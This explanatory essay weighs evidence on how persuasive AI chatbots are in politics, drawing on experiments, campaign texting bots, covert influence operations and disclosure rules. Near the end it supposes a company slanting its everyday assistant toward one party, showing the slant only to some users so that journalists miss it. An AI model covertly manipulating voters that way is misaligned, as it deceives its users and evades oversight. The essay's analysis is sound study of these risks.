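Politicians increasingly accuse AI companies of favouring the other side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether such accusations make an LLM less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on an issue such as whether rent control works or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

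Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources favoured by the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a leading politician from that party. Others saw a blank screen or a note about bias in general.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning cut persuasion by 28 percent, with a probable range of 16 to 40. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Warned participants also wrote more and argued back more.

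In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, short warnings cut opinion change by about 48 percent among 3,208 Americans. Naming the side the AI would argue for made no clear difference to how well the warnings worked.

Months of useful help could weaken this resistance. Someone whose assistant has been right about their tax return, their car and their child's rash may dismiss a politician's claim that the assistant is biased. But a long-term user also has more chances to notice when it is unfair.

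The experiments give some reason to think that people who trust AI would still resist its persuasion. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no evidence that the warning worked less well on people who trusted AI to give reliable information. The general warnings halved persuasion without detectably reducing people's trust in AI. People seem able to trust a chatbot on most subjects while discounting what it tells them about politics. If so, giving good advice on other subjects would do little to protect an assistant from a charge of political bias.

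General trust in AI differs from loyalty to one assistant after a year of use. Researchers could randomly assign people to either regular or occasional use of a very good assistant for six months, then warn half of each group before a political conversation. If the warning had less effect on the regular users, that would suggest months of help had weakened their resistance.

The warnings also came just before the conversation. In everyday use, people might hear an accusation in March and talk to their assistant about the election in October. A rival would need to keep repeating the accusation, but could broadcast it, which is a cheap way to make millions of private conversations less persuasive at once.

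### Adding up monthly conversations

Even without a relationship, repeated conversations might make up for the fading of each one's effect. Suppose an AI talks to someone once a month, each conversation moves their opinion by 10 points, and 40 percent of the accumulated effect lasts until the next conversation. These figures are close to those from the British policy experiments, where 36 to 42 percent of one model's effect remained after a month.

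The effect is 10 points after the first conversation. A month later 4 points remain, and the second conversation raises the total to 14. In general, if $E_n$ is the effect just after conversation $n$,

$$E_n = 10 + 0.4\,E_{n-1}$$

The effect stops growing when the amount lost each month equals the 10 points gained, which happens at

$$E = \frac{10}{1 - 0.4} \approx 16.7$$

The effect then ranges from about 16.7 points just after a conversation to 6.7 just before the next. A campaign that talked to someone every month for a year, finishing on the eve of the election, would gain 16.7 points, compared with 10 for a campaign that talked to them only on the eve. The first eleven conversations therefore add only 6.7 points in total. They are more useful as a backup in case the person isn't available on the last day.

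If a bias warning cut the gain from every conversation by 28 percent, the peak would fall from 16.7 points to 12.

In the model, gains are additive, so the twelfth conversation adds as much as the first. This can't hold for frequent contact, because with the same rate of fading, daily conversations that each added 10 points would level off at about 330 points on a 100-point scale. In practice the AI would run out of new arguments, and the people who were easiest to persuade would already have moved. In Kalla and Broockman's research, campaign methods that had worked months earlier usually had no effect when repeated. Growing trust could instead make later conversations more effective.

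The model also assumes that the same share of the effect disappears every month. If 40 percent survived each month, only about 1 percent would remain after five months. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that about a seventh of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. Part of the effect may fade quickly while the rest lasts, and small lasting gains could accumulate.

The next table shows how much these assumptions matter. The second row halves the gain from each new conversation. In the third row, 1.5 of the 10 points from each conversation last indefinitely, and the rest fades fast enough to leave 4 points after a month.

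| Assumption | After 1 conversation | After 2 | After 4 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains, constant decay | 10.0 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.7 |
| Each gain half the previous one | 10.0 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Part of each gain lasts | 10.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 30.0 |

All three rows are the same after one conversation, which is when most existing experiments stop. The first and third rows are still the same after two, so a trial that stopped there wouldn't show a difference between them. By the twelfth conversation, the third row is about 13 points ahead of the first, and the effect in the second row has nearly disappeared.

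All three rows describe people who keep coming back. If a fifth of users dropped out after each conversation, fewer than one in ten would reach the twelfth.

### Attachment to a leader

Human leaders formed relationships with millions of people long before chatbots existed. In a parasocial relationship, someone feels that they know a public figure who has no idea who they are. Father Coughlin built something like this with his radio listeners. He didn't need to know any of them, so these relationships took almost none of his time and attention. Any number of a demagogue's listeners can therefore become devoted followers, but he can answer only a few of them.

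*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies attachment theory, which psychologists developed to explain close bonds between people. It describes a reliable attachment figure as someone who comforts a person in distress and makes them feel secure enough to go out and do things. People form unusual attachments more readily when those close to them don't provide this. A leader who promises security to a whole country can't comfort one supporter who has just lost a job, but an AI companion can try. The paper also argues that AI companions make users want to look after them, which few other objects of attachment do.

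A political leader has some advantages over an AI companion. His followers share an attachment to the same man and can see each other at his rallies, while each companion user knows a private character. Followers can also easily express their loyalty by voting, because the leader is on the ballot. A companion has to turn its user's affection for it into support for a candidate, and the user may resent the attempt. No trial has compared the two kinds of attachment, so we don't know which would change more votes.

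A politician could try to combine a demagogue's reach with one-to-one persuasion by using a chatbot that speaks in his voice and replies to every supporter. It would start with trust that the unfamiliar chatbots in most experiments lacked. But it would appeal mainly to people who already like him, so it would probably be better at getting supporters to act than at winning new ones.

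## Evidence from election campaigns and everyday use

Some American politicians already use such chatbots. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like a candidate and text with thousands of voters at once. In the midterm elections of November 2026, these bots texted ordinary voters who, unlike the participants in most experiments, were not paid to keep talking.

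### Texting voters

A person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of the companies selling the bots, advises campaigns to introduce themselves in a sentence and then ask a question. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, compares the bot to a great volunteer who answers within 30 seconds in any language. The bots also record what each voter wants, which campaigns can use in later messages.

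Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI" (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026), and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that local people don't want. His team still used AI chatbots to text voters, because he saw them as another way to make people feel listened to.

Most voters ignore the texts. A partner at Vector Political, another vendor, told KERA News that 5 to 10 percent of people reply and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If so, between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 recipients have a long exchange. By July 2026 the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred texts. A few people talked to its bot for hours.

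The rate was similar in Wisconsin, where a group called Defend Our Courts used a Convos bot to support the liberal candidate Chris Taylor in the April 2026 state Supreme Court election. The group texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and by its own count just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9 percent (Urban Milwaukee, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Some of those replies may have been requests to stop.

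Taylor won easily, and Convos has published a case study of the race. But Convos was describing its own client's victory, and Taylor might have won by just as much without the bot. The reply count suggests the effect was small. In an experiment on immigration policy by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot's effect was still about 5 points after a month. If the Wisconsin bot had the same effect on those who replied, it gained Taylor about 500 supporters.

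The group may also have targeted the wrong voters. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so a bot that reminds supporters to vote might achieve more than one that argues with undecided voters.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Chen and colleagues built their framework for assessing chatbot persuasion on an idea from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter has to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because researchers pay everyone in them to receive the message. A campaign has to multiply the two:

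$$\text{people won over} = \text{people targeted} \times \text{share who receive it} \times \text{effect on those who do}$$

In their first experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher were about equally persuasive, both straight afterwards and five weeks later. They then estimated how many people each could win over in practice. A month of unskippable YouTube advertisements would reach about 42 million people and win over 21,000. Showing 130 million American adults a paid invitation to talk to the chatbot would produce 1.1 million conversations and win over 57,000.

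The chatbot appears to win over more people only because the team assumed that the video would keep 1 percent of its effect in practice. At the median expert's estimate of 14 percent, the video would win over 294,000 people, about five times as many as the chatbot. The assumption that the chatbot would keep its full effect also looks generous, since in the transcripts people recruited through Meta were less willing to engage with it than paid survey participants.

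Ben Tappin's point about exposure matters so much for AI because the number of people a message wins over is its persuasiveness multiplied by its audience size, and whichever of the two varies more usually has the greater effect. Suppose one message is three times as persuasive as average and reaches an average audience, while another is average in persuasiveness but reaches 100 times as many people. The second wins over about 33 times as many people as the first.

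AI's effect was about 1.6 times that of elite debaters, which is a small lead by this standard. A campaign that employed debaters could make up the difference by getting 16 voters in every thousand to reply instead of 10.

A more persuasive chatbot could also reach more people, because users who find it convincing may come back to it or recommend it to friends. But most people who ignore a campaign's text never find out how persuasive the chatbot is.

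The low reply rates put a limit on what a campaign bot can do. Suppose 2 percent of voters complete a conversation, about twice the rate in Wisconsin, and 1.9 points of the effect persist, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues. The average shift across all voters is

$$0.02 \times 1.9 = 0.038 \approx 0.04 \text{ points}$$

on a 0-to-100 scale of opinion. If opinions translated directly into votes, which is unlikely, this would be about 4,000 votes in an electorate of 10 million. That could decide an extremely close election, but it is far less than radio seems to have achieved in Germany.

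### The case that AI persuasion is missing

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, we should see the results by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this and lost badly. If the advertisements had won people over, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also cites a texting campaign in which only 1.7 percent of targeted voters replied to a chatbot.

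He thinks the experiments made persuasion unusually easy. Participants had volunteered their attention, and people who agree to discuss a political issue with a stranger may not hold strong views about it. The AI could also write long, coherent paragraphs to someone who was willing to trust it.

The texting figures are good evidence for this view, but the advertising figures aren't. An advertisement made with AI is still a broadcast, so it lacks the interactivity that made chatbots more persuasive than written messages. Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements.

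The polls are a slightly better test, but an imprecise one. A poll already reflects any advertisement that voters saw before the pollster called, so only later changes in opinion would show up as an error. Polls can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to AI. Harvard Gazette's *You like Ike. But AI may help campaigns figure how to ensure* (2026) notes that pollsters have trouble reaching younger people and those without a college education. And if texting bots moved average opinion by a few hundredths of a point, a four-point error would have hidden the effect.

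The midterm results make a large AI-driven swing to the Republicans unlikely, but they are weak evidence of how persuasive a chatbot is once someone is talking to it. Tadepalli's subtitle mostly blames AI's inability to make people listen, which fits the framework of Chen and colleagues.

The bots' effect may also depend on which party uses them. In their later comparison of seven models, Chen and colleagues found that AI was much more persuasive when it argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. They tested only two issues, but if the result holds more widely, the Republicans' head start with AI may have helped them less than it seemed.

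Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, made a similar argument two months before the midterms in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit good uses of AI as well as bad ones. For example, a chatbot that is excellent at talking people out of conspiracy theories can't help someone who never opens it.

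The evidence for his point about attention is strong. His point about existing views fits some subjects better than others. In the experiments on British policies, AI's lead over human persuaders was largest among people who initially opposed the proposal. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the lead at 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinion and 3.7 points for someone three-quarters of the way up, though people who already agreed had less room to move. The lead was also slightly larger among people who knew less about the issue. But in the American presidential election, where most people knew the candidates and favoured a party, each side's chatbot moved preferences by only about 1.5 points.

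### Why an effect could be hard to see

One reply to Tadepalli is that campaigns have only just started using these tools. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* cites a summer 2026 survey which found that 87 percent of campaigns and strategists used AI in their work. But using AI to draft an email is very different from having it talk to voters. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in its first year and wanted 100 for its second. By July 2026 it had signed up about half that number.

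At a Harvard event, strategists from both parties predicted that 2028 would be the first real AI presidential campaign. Sara Fagen, who worked for President George W. Bush, expects that a campaign will eventually be able to send 20 million people "20 million different campaigns", though probably not by 2028. She is now a data and technology consultant, so she has a commercial interest in that happening. Wider adoption could make the exposure problem worse, because a voter who gets messages from twelve bots may stop answering any of them. Some people in the texting business already find political texts annoying.

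A second reply is that ordinary campaign data can't reveal effects of this size. Suppose a campaign has 1.1 million names, texts a random half of them and later checks who voted. Of those it texts, 0.9 percent have a conversation, and each conversation raises the chance of voting by 5 percentage points. Turnout in the texted half then rises by 0.045 points. But if about half of all these people vote, chance alone would typically make the two halves differ by

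$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{550{,}000}} \approx 0.001$$

or 0.1 points, about twice the effect the campaign is looking for. To have a good chance of detecting it, the campaign would need about 19 million people in each half.

The campaign could run a much cheaper test by texting everyone and randomly assigning only the people who reply. Half of them would talk to the persuasive bot, and half would get a polite answer with the date of the election. With 10,000 replies, chance would typically produce a difference of 1 point, so a 5-point effect would be easy to detect. Broockman and Kalla did the same in Miami when they compared only voters who had come to the door. A vendor with 20,000 conversations has enough for this test, and should run it before writing another case study if it wants to show that its bot wins votes.

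### Covert operations

The most effective AI persuasion may also be secret. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on people in Russia, China and Iran who used ChatGPT for covert influence operations. Tadepalli finds these operations very weak. The first report covered five of them, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures whether an operation has spread to real audiences. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

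Tadepalli makes the same point about a domestic example. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that a one-line post from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind on the subject.

Posting in public is closer to broadcasting than to one-to-one persuasion. But Hackenburg and colleagues, citing a September 2026 threat report by Anthropic, write that covert operations reportedly use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

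Private conversations would be harder for outsiders to measure. They produce no likes or shares, so an operation could score low on measures of public spread and still persuade the people it talked to. AI companies can read the transcripts of accounts they catch misusing their models, but they may mostly catch the careless ones. An operator who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no transcripts for these companies to read.

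This is a good reason not to treat OpenAI's reports as complete, but it isn't evidence that secret operations work, because a hidden operation is compatible with any election result. Covert operators also find it even harder than campaigns do to get voters to engage, because they have to start conversations with strangers through fake accounts. A voter who ignores a text from a real candidate has even less reason to answer someone they have never heard of.

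### Voters who start the conversation

The exposure problem largely disappears when voters go to a chatbot themselves. Millions of Americans did this before the midterms, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Some chatbots got facts about voting wrong, and some recommended candidates. About half of American adults told the Pew Research Center earlier in 2026 that they used chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users searched for information with them. That is about one adult in five, though most of the searches were probably not about politics.

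Some politicians now try to influence chatbots' answers instead of building a bot of their own. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, has a tool called CampSight that tracks how chatbots describe candidates. Marketplace reported on a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area who found that chatbots seemed not to recognise the office he was running for. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that the site would list the race. Some advisers tell candidates to make sure they appear on Wikipedia and Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that AI developers use.

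This gives a demagogue an easy way to combine broadcasting with personal contact. He publishes one page, and chatbots may repeat parts of it in thousands of conversations, each time as an answer to the user's question. A voter might trust this more than a campaign text because it seems to come from a neutral source. But his rivals can publish pages too, and he can't control how chatbots use his. They may well mention his claim only to say that it is false.

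Chatbots can also affect elections when nobody is trying to persuade voters. In Scotland, one named a candidate who didn't exist and gave a voter the wrong district for their address. Mistakes like these could lose a candidate votes.

Everyday use of chatbots could weaken a demagogue. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the effect of AI persuasion depends on what it replaces. If someone asks a fairly accurate chatbot about immigration instead of listening to a partisan radio host, the demagogue loses a listener, but not if that person would otherwise have read a good newspaper or nothing at all.

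### How daily use changes the calculation

Suppose the company behind a popular assistant decided to favour one side, and about a fifth of voters asked the assistant about politics. That is roughly the share of adults who use chatbots to search for information.

The table compares this with the campaign bot, using the follow-up study's 12.9 points for a recent conversation and 1.9 for one held months earlier.

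| Case | Share of voters reached | Effect left on election day (points) | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign bot, one conversation months earlier | 2% | 1.9 | 0.04 |
| Campaign bot, one conversation just before the vote | 2% | 12.9 | 0.26 |
| Everyday assistant, one conversation months earlier | 20% | 1.9 | 0.38 |
| Everyday assistant, conversations up to the vote | 20% | 12.9 | 2.6 |
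| Everyday assistant, US presidential race | 20% | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The figure in the fourth row is 68 times the figure in the first. Ten times as many people hear from the assistant, and the effect on each is about seven times as large because it has had no time to fade. Daily use therefore gives the persuader an audience and lets the assistant return to a subject before people forget. A shift of 2.6 points is close to the 2.9 points that Nazi radio is estimated to have added to the party's vote in March 1933, although the first figure measures opinions and the second measures votes.

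The fourth row is an upper estimate in some ways. The 12.9 points came from AI instructed to persuade, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Most people who ask an assistant about an election want a quick answer, and everyday use for recipes and spreadsheets doesn't expose them to any politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also says it is unclear whether people outside a survey will put up with the most persuasive conversations, which were long and full of information. In the last row, party loyalty cuts the shift to 0.3 points even though the audience is just as large.

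The table also leaves out people who hear the assistant's views second-hand. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* raises the possibility that AI could influence even people who refuse to talk to a chatbot, through their allies, constituents and social media feeds. In Hamburg, social ties seem to have spread the effect of the Nazi marches well beyond the streets where they took place. If people repeat what an assistant told them, its views would reach more than a fifth of voters.

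A company that slanted its assistant's answers about political parties would risk getting caught. Journalists could detect a slant that applied to everyone by asking the assistant the same question hundreds of times and comparing its answers about each party. They would struggle to detect one that appeared only for certain users, such as undecided voters in a close district. The experiments suggest that tailoring adds little to persuasion, but it could be very useful for avoiding detection.

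### Who controls the channel

A campaign that wants to talk to voters individually usually has to use a system that someone else controls. Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told KERA News that social media companies own the relationship with the voters on their platforms. Texting appeals to campaigns partly because texts don't have to compete with a platform's algorithm, but it still depends on voters choosing to answer.

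Governments can also close a channel. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, residents got automated calls in an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission then made AI-generated voice calls illegal, according to Urban Milwaukee. The rule targeted voices, not the text that the campaign bots of 2026 used.

Other rules require disclosure, and their effect depends on what people are told. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot told some people that it was a human and others that it was an AI. This made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them, immediately or five weeks later. The Wisconsin bot already introduced itself as a virtual assistant, so a law that required only that disclosure would not have affected it.

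Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do seems to work much better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosures in chats about 60 British policy positions, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive about them in earlier work. Before the chat, some participants saw a card that revealed the chatbot's intent to persuade and showed its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by 6 to 8 points. A different disclosure had no detectable effect.

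A law could require campaigns to show voters such a card, but foreign operators would ignore it. It also might not help with a slanted everyday assistant, whose written instructions could look neutral if the slant came from the model's training.

The European Union's AI Act goes beyond disclosure by banning AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. This could cover an assistant that lies to voters, but probably not one that persuades them with many accurate claims. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. An assistant that mentioned only the facts that helped one candidate would be a borderline case, and it isn't obvious how anyone would prove the harm in court.

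AI companies also set their own limits. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from using its services for political campaigning or to manipulate or deceive people. Policies like this keep a campaign from using the best-known models, but it can turn to a more permissive company or train an open model itself. The policies also mainly restrict customers, so a company that favoured a candidate in its own assistant would be responsible for enforcing its rules against itself.

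A demagogue today could therefore get a persuasive model fairly easily, but not the daily audience of a popular assistant. To reach that audience, he would need help from the company that runs the assistant, or enough power over the company to demand it.
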